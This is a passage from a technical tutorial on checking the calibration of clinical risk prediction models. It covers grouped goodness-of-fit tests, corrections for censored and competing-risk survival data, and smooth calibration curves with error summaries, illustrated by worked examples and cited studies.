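Using ten groups and making them equal in size are both conventions. Another version of the test groups patients by equal ranges of predicted risk, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, which can leave some groups with very few patients.

Henzi and colleagues tested how much such choices matter, using predictions of credit card default for 6,000 customers in Taiwan. They ran the test in 80 ways, with five grouping procedures and between 5 and 20 groups. The p-values for the same predictions ranged from 0.00 to 0.91, so a researcher could have chosen a grouping to get the desired result. For example, with groups of equal width, the predictions failed the test with seven groups (p = 0.00) but passed with eight (p = 0.38).

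The range makes the test look somewhat less stable than it would usually be. Many customers had identical predictions, and the procedures differed mainly in how they split these ties. Of the 24 tests that rejected the predictions, 16 came from a procedure that sorted tied customers by whether they defaulted, which analysts would not normally do on purpose. The predictions passed all 32 tests that used roughly equal groups and kept tied customers together.

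Grouping can also hide errors. Suppose a model predicts a 35% risk of death for each of 25 patients and 45% for each of another 25. If 14 of the first 25 and 6 of the second 25 die, the observed risks are 56% and 24%. But if all 50 patients are in one group, the average predicted risk is 40%, so the 20 deaths match the prediction and the group adds nothing to the statistic. As two separate groups, the same patients would add 9.3.

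Smaller groups make this less likely, but their observed risks are less certain. No grouping by predicted risk can reveal opposite errors among patients with the same prediction. If a model gives both men and women a 40% risk when the true risks are 60% for men and 20% for women, the errors cancel out in a group with equal numbers of each.

A model can therefore pass even if it leaves out something important. Ebrahim and El-Kotory fitted a model of low birth weight to 188 births without allowing the effect of the mother's weight to depend on her age or on whether she smoked. Earlier work on the same data had found that it depended on both. The model passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test (p = 0.26) and nearly all the other tests they tried. The small sample may also have been part of the reason.

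### What the p-value leaves out

The formula squares the differences, so it ignores their direction. If 4, 7, 16 and 24 patients had died in the worked example, instead of 6, 13, 24 and 36, the statistic would still be 5.68, but the model's risks would be too high in every group instead of too low. The plot shows whether the risks are too high or too low.

Ignoring direction also makes the test less sensitive to a model that is wrong in the same direction for everyone. In the worked example, all four groups had more deaths than predicted. A test that compared only the totals, 79 observed against 65 expected, would reject the model with a p-value of about 0.02.

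*A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* reports a similar case, in which researchers built a model in China to predict who would develop several heart and metabolic diseases and tested it on an American cohort. The model passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with a p-value of 0.577, although there were 1.5 times as many cases as it predicted. The researchers recognised that the test has little power to detect this kind of error and did not treat the result as proof of good calibration. The two figures can describe the same predictions only if the model predicted no more than about 25 cases, because with more the test statistic would have been larger than the one reported.

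The p-value doesn't measure the size of the errors either, so a higher one doesn't mean better calibration. The model with errors of 10 to 20 points in 40 patients had a p-value of 0.28, while the one with errors of 2 to 12 points in 200 patients had 0.22. Even when two models are tested on the same patients, their predictions may sort those patients into different groups. Haider and colleagues therefore use the test only to decide whether each model passes, not to rank the models.

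If a model gives every patient the same risk, as when a doctor uses the Kaplan-Meier estimate for the whole population, patients can't be sorted into groups by predicted risk. Stata keeps patients with equal predictions together, so it forms a single group. Splitting the ties at random would produce ten groups with the same predicted risk, and any differences in their observed death rates would be due to chance. We can only check whether the predicted total number of deaths is right. If the model predicts a 40% risk for each of 1,000 patients and 400 die, it is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish patients at high risk from those at low risk.

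Some methodologists reject the test because of these weaknesses. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new patients, advises against it because the p-value depends on arbitrary groups and on sample size, and does not show the size or direction of an error. It recommends a calibration plot with a smooth curve, together with measures of the size of the errors. Guffey (2012), in *Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test*, considers the test's most important disadvantage to be that a failure does not indicate why the model fits poorly.

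### Choosing the horizon

A model that is well calibrated at one time horizon can be poorly calibrated at another. Suppose 20% of patients die within a year of an operation and everyone else lives for at least five more years. A model that assumes the same chance of death each year could correctly predict a 20% risk at one year. At five years it would predict 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but the observed risk would still be 20%.

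The horizon should therefore match the decision that the prediction will inform. A hospital trying to reduce early readmissions might need predictions for 30 days, while a patient deciding about a long course of treatment might care about five years. A small change in the horizon can matter a great deal. Haider and colleagues describe a cancer patient whose predicted chance of survival was 80% at six months but 30% at twelve.

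Software may choose a horizon if the user doesn't. In *SurvivalEVAL*, Qi, Sun and Greiner (2023) present a package that computes several measures of survival predictions. They say researchers should choose the Brier score's horizon to suit their aims, but the package defaults to the median time in the data set, which may have no medical significance. In their example of 1-calibration, they set the horizon at 1,000 days, and a model of breast cancer recurrence passed with a p-value of 0.479.

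The data also limit the choice of time. If only 2% of 200 patients die in the first month, a one-month test with ten groups has an average of 0.4 deaths per group, which is too few to learn much from. By a later time there will be more deaths, but fewer patients may have been followed for long enough.

Researchers should choose both the groups and the horizon before they see the results. Otherwise they could test a model at several horizons and report only one that it passed. If patients will receive predictions for one, three and five years, researchers should check the model separately at each.

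## Observed deaths when some patients are censored

To compare predicted with observed deaths, we need to know how many patients in each group died by the horizon. If even one patient left follow-up before then, we may not know the number. The usual solution is to estimate each group's observed risk from its own Kaplan-Meier curve. The test statistic must also change, because an estimate from incomplete follow-up is less certain than a count.

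### Three answers for one group

In an example group of ten patients with a horizon of 12 months, three are known to have died, at 3, 7 and 10 months. Three others left follow-up alive, at 5, 8 and 9 months, and the remaining four were still alive at 12 months. The number who died within the year is therefore between three and six.

| Treatment of the three censored patients | Calculation | Observed risk |
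|---|---|---|
| Count them as alive | 3/10 | 30% |
| Leave them out | 3/7 | 43% |
| Kaplan-Meier | 1 − 9/10 × 7/8 × 4/5 | 37% |

In the Kaplan-Meier calculation, ten patients were at risk at month 3, eight at month 7 and five at month 10.

Suppose the model's average predicted risk for this group was 40%. The prediction looks ten percentage points too high if we count the censored patients as alive, three points too low if we leave them out, and three points too high if we use the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

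### The D'Agostino-Nam test

In 2004, D'Agostino and Nam published a version of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test that uses the Kaplan-Meier risk in place of the count of deaths. Its statistic is

DN = sum over groups of (K − p)² / (p·(1 − p)/n),

where K is the group's Kaplan-Meier risk at the horizon, p is its average predicted risk and n is its number of patients. If nobody is censored, the formula gives the same result as the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic.

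Guffey noticed that the formula printed in 2004 leaves out the factor n, although the program that D'Agostino and Nam supplied includes it. In simulations with large samples, the printed formula almost never rejected a model.

Even the correct formula has a flaw. Its denominator is the variance that the share of deaths would have if all n patients had been followed to the horizon. For the ten patients, this is 0.40 × 0.60/10, or 0.024. But three of them left early, so the estimate is less certain than that. The usual way to calculate the variance of a Kaplan-Meier estimate is Greenwood's formula,

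Var(K) = S² × sum over death times of d_i / (n_i·(n_i − d_i)),

where S = 1 − K is the estimated survival probability, and d_i and n_i are again the deaths and the number at risk at each death time. Here it gives

0.63² × (1/90 + 1/56 + 1/20) = 0.031.

The death at month 10 contributes almost two-thirds of the sum in brackets, because only five patients were left by then. The resulting variance is about what we would get from seven or eight patients with complete follow-up.

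A denominator that is too small makes the statistic too large. If the variance were understated by this much in all ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model would fail the test about 17% of the time instead of 5%. Soave and Strug (2018), in *Testing Calibration of Cox Survival Models at Extremes of Event Risk*, also attribute the problem to a variance that ignores censoring, and note that it gets worse as censoring increases.

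Guffey measured the effect by fitting correct Cox models to simulated data sets of 1,000 patients, then testing each model on the same patients, divided into ten groups. A sound test would reject about 5% of these models.

| Patients censored | Rejected, horizon at the end of follow-up | Rejected, horizon halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 30.8% | 3.7% |
| 80% | 87.7% | 24.3% |

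The figures for the end of follow-up are a worst case, since hardly anyone is still under observation by then. Guffey notes that published studies tend to use a horizon at half or three-quarters of the longest follow-up. The rates in the first row are probably so low partly because Guffey tested the models on the same data used to fit them. The size of the error also depended on the shape of the baseline death rate. Researchers don't know that shape in advance for real patients, so they can't tell whether the test is too strict or too lenient for their data.

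The percentage of censored patients is of little use unless we also know when they left. Demler, Paynter and Cook (2018), in *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data*, analysed 27,464 participants in the Women's Health Study, of whom 36.6% were censored before year 10 but only 1.4% before year 8. A check at year 8 would have almost complete data, but one at year 10 would have to account for more than a third of the women leaving early.

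### Replacing the variance

The Greenwood-Nam-D'Agostino test, which Demler and colleagues introduced in 2015, puts Greenwood's variance in the denominator:

GND = sum over groups of (K − p)² / Var(K).

They compare the total with a chi-square distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of groups. For new patients, G degrees of freedom is the better choice, as it is for the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. With ten groups, using nine degrees of freedom instead of ten would raise the rate of false rejections from 5% to about 8%.

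In their 2018 simulations, Demler and colleagues compared a correct model that used two predictors with a model that left one out. They grouped people by both models' predictions at once, with cutoffs at 5% and 20%, so someone at 4% under one model and 6% under the other was in a different group from someone at 4% under both. In the simulations, 10% of people had the event and 0%, 25% or 50% were censored.

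The test rejected the correct model about 5% of the time or less at all three censoring rates. To have an 80% chance of rejecting the incomplete model, it needed at least 5,000 people and a strong missing predictor, with a hazard ratio of at least 1.7 to 2.2. (The hazard ratio is the factor by which a one-unit increase in the predictor multiplies the event rate.) A Hosmer-Lemeshow test on ten groups formed from the incomplete model's predictions rejected that model only about 5% of the time, as often as it would reject a correct one.

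The groups improved detection, not the new variance. The complete model's predictions reflect the missing predictor, so grouping by them separates people who get similar predictions from the incomplete model. The same happened with real data from the Women's Health Study, where a model of cardiovascular risk without smoking failed the test (p < 0.001) and the model with smoking passed (p = 0.39). Someone with only one model who groups patients by its predictions doesn't get this benefit, whichever variance they use.

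Demler and colleagues say the uncorrected test becomes "too conservative" as censoring gets heavier, which would normally mean that it rejects too few models. The variance calculation above and Guffey's results for heavy censoring both suggest that it rejects too many.

Researchers have since applied the corrected test to clinical models. For example, *Modeling Personalized Adjuvant TreaTment in EaRly stage coloN cancer (PATTERN)* used it to check a colon cancer model at 36 months, dividing patients into tenths by predicted risk. The R package survival.calib runs the test either on groups the user defines or by a protocol its developers recommend.

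### Groups with few deaths

Greenwood's formula works poorly in small groups. Demler and colleagues cite earlier work in which it understated the variance by up to 25%. In the group of ten, an error of that size would cancel the correction, because 0.024 is about 23% below 0.031. According to *Comparing survival curves based on medians*, the formula tends to understate the variance in general, which leads to too many rejections.

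Another difficulty is that the variance now depends on the observed deaths. If nobody in a group dies before the horizon, Greenwood's variance is zero and the statistic can't be calculated. A group with very few deaths can also add too much to the statistic. Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk for 50 patients, all followed to the horizon, and one dies when two were expected. The group adds 0.5 to the D'Agostino-Nam statistic but 1.0 to the corrected one, because the low observed risk also lowers the estimated variance.

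Demler and colleagues therefore merge any group with fewer than five events with a neighbouring group, and reduce the degrees of freedom to match. The group of ten had three deaths, so it would have to be merged. Merging makes the statistic more reliable, but opposite errors in the merged groups can then cancel out.

### The Grønnesby-Borgan test

Grønnesby and Borgan took a different approach in 1996. Instead of estimating how many deaths there would have been with complete follow-up, they calculate how many the model expects during the follow-up that took place. Each patient's expected number is the model's death rate added up over the time that the patient was under observation. For a Cox model, a patient's difference between observed and expected deaths is

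M = δ − exp(β·x) · Λ₀(Y),

where δ is 1 if the patient died under observation and 0 otherwise, Y is the time of death or last contact, and Λ₀(Y) is the baseline death rate added up to that time. Statisticians call M a martingale residual.

We can do this for the ten patients if we suppose that the model gives each of them the same constant death rate. A 40% risk of death over 12 months corresponds to a rate of 0.0426 deaths per month. The ten patients were observed for a total of 90 months, so the predicted number of deaths is 90 × 0.0426, or 3.8, compared with the three that occurred. A patient who leaves at month 5 adds only five months to the total, so we don't need to estimate what happened to them later.

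The expected number is a sum of rates rather than probabilities, so it can exceed the number of patients. Guffey applied the test to a trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. In the highest-risk group of 32 patients, the model's expected number of deaths was 35.9, and 30 patients died.

The test adds up the differences in each group and asks whether the sums are further from zero than chance would usually make them. As Soave and Strug explain, it is equivalent to a short procedure with standard software:

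1. Fit the Cox model and calculate each patient's risk score.
2. Divide the patients into groups by risk score.
3. Add group membership to the model as an extra predictor, and test whether it improves the fit.

If the model is right, a patient's group should add no information beyond the risk score. The test compares the result to a chi-square distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom.

In the simulations where the D'Agostino-Nam test rejected up to 87.7% of correct models, the Grønnesby-Borgan test rejected between 4.6% and 6.8%. Guffey recommended the Grønnesby-Borgan test for this reason, three years before the version of the D'Agostino-Nam test with Greenwood's variance appeared. Demler and colleagues say that their Greenwood version performed about as well as the Grønnesby-Borgan test in their 2015 study, and sometimes better, while Soave and Strug describe its power in the same study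 as comparable or lower. In the 2018 simulations, Demler and colleagues found the Grønnesby-Borgan test more powerful.

That extra power depends on the Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards, which is that the ratio between two patients' death rates stays constant during follow-up. The test is therefore unsuitable for a random survival forest, whose predicted curves can cross. The Greenwood version needs only each patient's predicted probability at the horizon, so it works with any model.

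The Grønnesby-Borgan test has two further drawbacks for checking a survival probability. It normally covers all of follow-up, so errors in opposite directions before and after the five-year mark could offset each other. It also estimates the baseline death rate from the patients being tested, which forces the total expected deaths to equal the total observed. Suppose a hospital adopts a published Cox model and its patients die at twice the predicted rate, whatever their risk score. The re-estimated baseline rate would be double the published one, so the model would pass even though every patient's predicted survival probability was too high.

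The number of groups affects both kinds of test. To keep false rejections near 5%, earlier simulations led to a rule for the Grønnesby-Borgan test of one group for every 40 deaths, with at least two groups and at most ten. The liver trial had 125 deaths, which means three groups. The Grønnesby-Borgan test passed Guffey's model with three groups (p = 0.64) and with ten (p = 0.37). The D'Agostino-Nam test was less stable:

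| Horizon | p-value, 3 groups | p-value, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0.309 | 0.021 |
| End of follow-up (12.5 years) | 0.011 | 0.340 |

The model fails the test with ten groups at the earlier horizon and with three at the later one. Yadlowsky, Basu and Tian (2019), in *A Calibration Metric for Risk Scores with Survival Data*, criticise grouped tests for depending on subjective choices such as the number of groups, and propose estimating the average size of the error instead.

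Soave and Strug object instead that tests covering all groups can miss errors among the few patients at very high or very low risk, who are the most likely to have their treatment changed. They developed a version of the Grønnesby-Borgan test that concentrates on the two ends of the risk range. In simulations where the fitted model left out interactions between predictors, their version detected the problem more often than the original in most cases, though the original did slightly better for some of the larger interactions.

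### Different rates of leaving within a group

In the earlier example of low-grade and high-grade tumours, the pooled Kaplan-Meier estimate was wrong because patients with one grade left more often. The same can happen within a group in a calibration test. If the group's higher-risk members leave more often, even a correct model will seem to overestimate risk.

Narrower groups reduce this problem, because their members have more similar predictions. They don't help if patients with the same predicted risk die at different times. Imagine 200 patients who all have a 40% risk of dying within 12 months. In the first hundred, 40 die in month 1 and the rest survive the year. In the second hundred, the deaths come in month 11, but half of these patients leave in month 6, again for unrelated reasons. The calculation goes as follows:

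- In month 1, 40 of 200 patients die, which gives a factor of 160/200, or 0.80.
- In month 6, 50 patients leave, and 110 remain.
- In month 11, 20 of the 110 die, which gives a factor of 90/110, or 0.82.

The estimated survival probability is 65%, so the observed risk is 35% instead of 40%. In effect, the calculation gives the patients who left the average risk of everyone still present, including 60 people from the first hundred who were no longer going to die that year. Grouping by predicted risk can't reveal this error because all 200 predictions are identical. Greenwood's variance doesn't help either, because the error is in the estimate itself, and a larger sample would only make the wrong result look more certain.

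Haider and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that death and censoring times are independent. When this assumption is doubtful, researchers can use each patient's characteristics to estimate their chance of staying in follow-up, then calculate censoring weights from that estimate. These weights are not enough if patients leave because of worsening health that the data don't record.

### Deaths from other causes

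So far, the event has been death from any cause, but many models predict one disease or one cause of death. A patient who dies of something else first can never have that event. Statisticians call the other death a competing event. Researchers often treat such patients as censored, but Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* that this overstates the risk of the predicted event and could lead to overtreatment.

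Suppose that the model predicts death from cancer, and that in the group of ten, the three deaths at 3, 7 and 10 months were from cancer. Suppose also that the patients who left at 5, 8 and 9 months died of heart attacks. We then know all ten outcomes, and exactly 30% of the group died of cancer within the year. A Kaplan-Meier curve that treats the heart attack deaths as censored still gives 37%, because it redistributes those patients' share to the people still alive, which assumes that the patients who died of heart attacks could still die of cancer.

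The same calculation for heart attacks, with the cancer deaths treated as censored, also gives a risk of 37%. With 40% of patients still alive, the probabilities of the three possible outcomes add up to 114%.

The Aalen-Johansen estimate avoids this. At each time when someone dies of cancer, it multiplies the estimated share of the group that is still alive by the proportion of those at risk who die of cancer at that moment, and then adds up the results:

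F(t\*) = sum over cancer death times t_i ≤ t\* of S(t_i−) · c_i/n_i.

Here c_i is the number of cancer deaths at t_i, n_i is the number at risk, and S(t_i−) is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival from all causes just before t_i. In the example, 100%, 80% and 50% of the group are alive just before the three cancer deaths, and the proportions dying, c_i/n_i, are 1/10, 1/8 and 1/5. Each death adds 10 percentage points, for a total of 30%.

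The estimate can also handle true censoring. If the patient who left at 8 months was lost to follow-up, and only the other two died of heart attacks, the share alive just before month 10 is 58% instead of 50%. The last cancer death then adds 11.7 points, and the estimated cancer risk is 32%. The Kaplan-Meier figure is 37% in both cases.

Competing events are sometimes more common than the event of interest. In a sample of 50,000 breast cancer patients that Sierra and colleagues used to compare models, about 12% had the event of interest and 21% had a competing event.

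A Kaplan-Meier check may not reveal the problem if the model's developers also treated other deaths as censored. Their model might predict a 37% risk of dying of cancer for the group of ten, which matches the Kaplan-Meier estimate even though only 30% die of cancer. A model that accounts for other causes of death, as the PREVENT equations do, would correctly predict 30% but seem to underestimate the risk.

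The Kaplan-Meier figure is at best an estimate of what would happen if nobody could die of anything else, and even then it is reliable only if the causes of death are unrelated. A patient who asks about the chance of dying of cancer within a year usually wants to know the chance given that people also die of other causes, such as heart attacks, and that chance depends on those causes too. Sierra and colleagues give the example of a cancer therapy that has no effect on the cancer but causes more cardiovascular deaths. Fewer patients would then die of cancer, because more would die of heart disease first.

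In a grouped test of such a model, the Aalen-Johansen risk replaces K, and the denominator has to be the variance of that estimate instead of Greenwood's variance. Demler and colleagues did not simulate competing events, but they expect that their test could be extended in a similar way.

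## Smooth calibration curves and the size of the error

A grouped plot depends on where the groups begin and end. A calibration curve needs no groups because it estimates the observed risk at every predicted value. To estimate the risk at 30%, for example, we can use patients with predictions near 30%, giving more weight to those at 29% than to those at 22%.

If we know every patient's outcome at the horizon, standard smoothing software can draw the curve from the predictions and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. If some patients left the study early, we need a method that can handle the missing outcomes.

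### Fitting a second survival model

One solution comes from Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*. They fit a second survival model whose only predictor is the first model's prediction:

1. Use the model under test to calculate each patient's risk p of dying by the horizon t\*.
2. Transform it to z = log(−log(1 − p)).
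3. Fit a flexible survival model to everyone's follow-up times, including those of censored patients, with z as the only predictor.
4. For each patient, read off the second model's risk of death by t\*. This is the estimated observed risk.
5. Plot it against p.

The transformation suits Cox models, in which z equals the patient's score β·x plus a constant. If the model under test is a correct Cox model, the logarithm of the death rate is linear in z with slope 1, so the second model only needs to fit a straight line.

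For predicted risks of 10%, 40% and 80%, z is −2.25, −0.67 and 0.48. If the slope in the second model is 0.8 instead of 1, and the curve crosses the diagonal at 40%, the distances from −0.67 shrink by a fifth and the three values become −1.93, −0.67 and 0.25. Reversing the transformation, with p = 1 − exp(−exp(z)), gives observed risks of 13%, 40% and 72%, so the predictions were too extreme.

Austin and colleagues try two kinds of second model. One is a Cox model with a restricted cubic spline, a smooth curve made of pieces that join at points called knots. This model is easy to fit with standard software, but it assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio between patients' death rates stays constant during follow-up. The other is hazard regression, which lets that ratio change.

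### Pseudo-observations

Another route gives each patient a number that stands in for the outcome. Mozumder, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation*, calculate it with the jackknife, which means repeating an estimate with one patient left out:

θ_i = n·K − (n − 1)·K_(−i).

Here K is the Kaplan-Meier risk at the horizon for all n patients, and K_(−i) is the same estimate without patient i. With competing events, the Aalen-Johansen risk replaces K. If nobody is censored, θ_i is 1 for patients who died by the horizon and 0 for the others.

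For the four patients in the first Kaplan-Meier example, K was 62.5%.

| Patient | Follow-up | Risk without this patient | Pseudo-observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died at 1 year | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | Alive at 6 years | 100% | −0.5 |
| 3 | Lost at 2 years | 67% | 0.5 |
| 4 | Died at 3 years | 33% | 1.5 |

These pseudo-observations aren't probabilities, since they can be negative or greater than 1. But their average is 0.625, the Kaplan-Meier risk, and a smoother uses only averages. To get the curve, we smooth the pseudo-observations against the predicted risks as if they were ordinary outcomes.

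*calibmsm*, a paper on a software package for calibration plots, points out that pseudo-observations rest on the same assumptions as the estimate they are calculated from. For a Kaplan-Meier estimate of the whole sample, censoring must be unrelated to predicted risk. The earlier example of 200 patients with low-grade and high-grade tumours violates this assumption, because half the high-grade patients left right after diagnosis. A model that predicts a 20% risk for low-grade patients and 80% for high-grade patients is correct, but the pseudo-observations average 13% and 67%, so the model seems to overestimate both risks. Each of the 50 patients who left gets a value of 0.40, the pooled risk, although 80% of them die.

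Calculating the pseudo-observations separately for each grade fixes this. In practice, researchers calculate them within groups of patients with similar predicted risk. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* used 50 such groups only to fill in the outcomes, then smoothed across all of them.

### Weighting the observed deaths

*Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data* (van Klaveren, Austin and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest method. It gives each death observed by the horizon a censoring weight and counts everyone else as zero. In the four-patient example, Patient 1 counts as 1. Patient 4 counts as 1.5, because only two of the three patients under observation at year two stayed in the study. The total is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5% again. LOESS, a standard smoother that fits a small regression around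 each point, then turns the weighted deaths into a curve.

Van Klaveren and colleagues tested this on 2,000 simulated samples of 1,800 patients, with half the patients censored within ten years. The average bias was at most 0.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence bands contained the true value about 95% of the time. The largest bias was 5 percentage points and occurred when the true curve had a strong bend. They did not compare the method with the second-model approach.

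The routes differ in what they assume:

| Route | Death rates | Censoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model with a spline | Proportional | May depend on predicted risk |
| Hazard regression | Ratios may change over time | May depend on predicted risk |
| Pseudo-observations | No assumption | Unrelated to predicted risk, unless calculated within risk groups |
| Weighted LOESS | No assumption | Unrelated to predicted risk, unless the weights take it into account |

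None of them helps if patients with the same predicted risk leave at different rates and die at different times, as in the earlier example where a true risk of 40% came out as 35%.

### Measuring the error

The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is one of five numbers in common use. It is the Kaplan-Meier risk of all patients at the horizon divided by their average predicted risk. A ratio above 1 means the model predicted too few deaths.

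The calibration slope is the coefficient of z in the second Cox model when z enters linearly instead of as a spline. The predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too close together if it is above 1.

The other three come from the curve. If c_i is the curve's height at patient i's predicted risk p_i, the integrated calibration index is the average distance to the diagonal:

ICI = (1/n) · sum of |c_i − p_i| over all patients.

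E50 is the median of these distances, and E90 is their 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceed.

To see how they differ, take 100 patients and the curve with a slope of 0.8.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Observed risk (curve) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| 30 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| 20 | 80% | 72% | 8 points |

The ICI is (50 × 3 + 30 × 0 + 20 × 8)/100, or 3.1 percentage points. E50 is 3 points and E90 is 8. The average predicted risk is 33.0% and the average observed risk is 32.9%, so O/E is almost exactly 1. Someone who looked only at O/E would miss an error of 8 points in the patients at highest risk.

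In *Assessing Performance and Clinical Usefulness in Prediction Models With Survival Outcomes* (2022), McLernon, Giardiello and colleagues calculated all five for a breast cancer model. They built the model on 2,982 women in Rotterdam and tested it on 686 in Germany. Of the German women, 285 had a recurrence or died within five years, and 280 were censored before then.

| Summary | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
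|---|---|---|
| O/E | 1.02 | 0.91 to 1.14 |
| Slope | 1.06 | 0.82 to 1.30 |
| ICI | 3.0 points | 1.5 to 6.4 |
| E50 | 2.6 points | 0.9 to 6.6 |
| E90 | 7.5 points | 3.0 to 14.0 |

McLernon and colleagues judged the calibration good, and the estimates support that. But the intervals around those estimates also include a slope of 0.82, close to the one in the invented example, and errors of 14 points or more in a tenth of the women.

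### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, define four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

**Mean calibration** requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall observed risk, so O/E is enough to check it.

**Weak calibration** also requires a slope of 1, which rules out predictions that are generally too extreme or too moderate. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model can meet both conditions and still be miscalibrated in parts of the risk range. For example, its predicted risks might be too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

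So far, "calibration" has meant **moderate calibration**, where predicted and observed risks are equal at every predicted value. Checking it requires the whole curve, which the ICI, E50 and E90 summarise.

**Strong calibration** requires the prediction to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. The earlier model, which gave both men and women a 40% risk when their true risks were 60% and 20%, could be moderately but not strongly calibrated. None of the five summaries can establish that a model is strongly calibrated, and Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian.

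### How well the curves work in simulations

Austin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated population of a million people, whose true risks they knew. The death rate rose by 50% with each standard deviation increase in a single predictor. They drew 1,000 samples of 500, 1,000 or 10,000 people, fitted a Cox model to each, and plotted its calibration curve at five horizons using the same people. They censored between 0% and 60% of people at random.

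When the fitted model was correct, the average curve lay close to the diagonal at every level of censoring. Individual curves varied widely at the ends of the risk range in samples of 500 but very little in samples of 10,000. At late horizons, heavier censoring raised the ICI calculated with the Cox-spline method, even though the model was correct.

Two more simulations, without censoring, used wrong models. In one, the fitted model left out the square of the predictor. In the other, each standard deviation increase in a predictor doubled the death rate in half the population and had no effect in the rest, but the model assumed the same effect for everyone. The table gives the average ICI, in percentage points, at the time by which half the people had died.

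| Missing from the model | True ICI | Method | 500 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared term | 6.3 | Cox with spline | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Squared term | 6.3 | Hazard regression | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Interaction | 0.8 | Cox with spline | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Interaction | 0.8 | Hazard regression | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Both methods detected the missing squared term. The Cox-spline estimate stayed too high no matter how large the sample was. Proportional hazards held in this simulation, so the likely cause is that the spline, with only three knots, could not bend enough. Austin and colleagues had chosen three because more knots gave more erratic curves and a higher ICI when the model was correct.

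The missing interaction barely showed in these measures. The model was wrong about the predictor's effect, but its errors nearly cancelled out among people with the same predicted risk. Austin and colleagues conclude that the measures can't reliably detect this kind of omission.

They also compared a Cox model with a random survival forest on 7,608 patients with heart failure in Ontario hospitals. It was hard to tell from the plots alone which was better calibrated. With the spline method, the five-year ICI was 6.5 points for the Cox model and 7.7 for the forest. With hazard regression, it was 6.7 and 7.1. The choice of smoother changed the gap from 1.2 points to 0.4, and without confidence intervals we can't tell whether either gap is more than chance. The difference in E90 was clearer, at about 9 points for the Cox model and 13 for the forest with both methods.

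### Noise in the curve

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* how misleading a curve from a small sample can be. They took a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed that its probabilities were exactly right, and simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves gave observed risks from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risks ranged from about 60% to 100%.

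Curves are least stable where there are few patients, usually at the ends. Austin and colleagues therefore draw them only between the 1st and 99th percentiles of predicted risk and show the distribution of predictions on the same plot. Confidence bands also help readers see where a curve is uncertain.

The curve also depends on the amount of smoothing, which LOESS controls through the span, the share of patients used for each local regression. Van Klaveren and colleagues found that a span of 0.75 gave a stable curve, while a span of 0.25 followed local patterns more closely but risked following chance patterns too. An analyst could try several spans and pick the curve that makes the model look best, much as they could with different groupings.

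Noise also biases the ICI upwards. Chance pushes the curve above the diagonal in some places and below it in others, but the ICI counts both as positive errors. If the curve's height at a given prediction has a standard error of 3 points, a perfectly calibrated model's curve will be about 2.4 points from the diagonal there on average. This is probably why the model with the missing interaction had an estimated ICI of 1.8 points in samples of 500, when the true value was 0.8. A model tested on 500 patients can therefore look worse than an equally good one tested on 10,000.

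A confidence interval doesn't remove this bias. McLernon and colleagues bootstrapped theirs by recalculating the ICI on 500 samples drawn with replacement from the same women. Every recalculated ICI is positive, so the interval would exclude zero even for a perfect model.

### An estimate that can reach zero

Yadlowsky and colleagues avoid the bias by changing what they average. Their target is the mean squared calibration error,

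θ = E[w(p) · (p − c(p))²],

where c(p) is the true observed risk at prediction p and w(p) is a weight chosen by the analyst. The obvious estimate would square the distance between the prediction and the estimated curve, which makes every chance error positive. They instead replace one of the two factors with the patient's own outcome y, coded 1 for death by the horizon, and average

w(p) · (p − y) · (p − estimated c(p)).

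They also estimate each patient's curve value from other patients (cross-fitting). Suppose a perfect model gives some patients a 40% risk, and the curve from the other patients is at 43% by chance. Squaring the difference would give an error of 0.0009. The new formula instead multiplies the difference, −0.03, by 0.40 − y, which averages zero because 40% of these patients die. The chance error cancels out on average, and a single estimate of the error can be negative.

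For censored data, they fit the curve using Kaplan-Meier estimates that give more weight to patients with similar predictions. They average only over patients whose status at the horizon is known, using censoring weights that may depend on predicted risk. In 1,000 simulated samples of 500 patients with a perfect model, the average estimated error was 0.00008.

The weight w(p) determines which errors count most. With equal weights, predicting 1% when the truth is 5% counts the same as predicting 50% when the truth is 54%. Yadlowsky and colleagues also offer weights for relative error, so that the square root of θ is roughly a typical percentage error. Those weights become very large near 0% and 100%, so the calculation has to leave out the most extreme predictions.

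They applied the relative version to ten-year cardiovascular risk, using data from six US cohorts. They rebuilt the pooled cohort equations and a revised version on some of the participants and tested both, along with the older Framingham score, on the rest.

| Calculator | Estimate of θ | 95% confidence interval | Relative error at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised equations | 0.006 | −0.034 to 0.047 | 22% |
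| Pooled cohort equations | 0.026 | −0.027 to 0.079 | 28% |
| Framingham | 0.163 | 0.083 to 0.244 | 49% |

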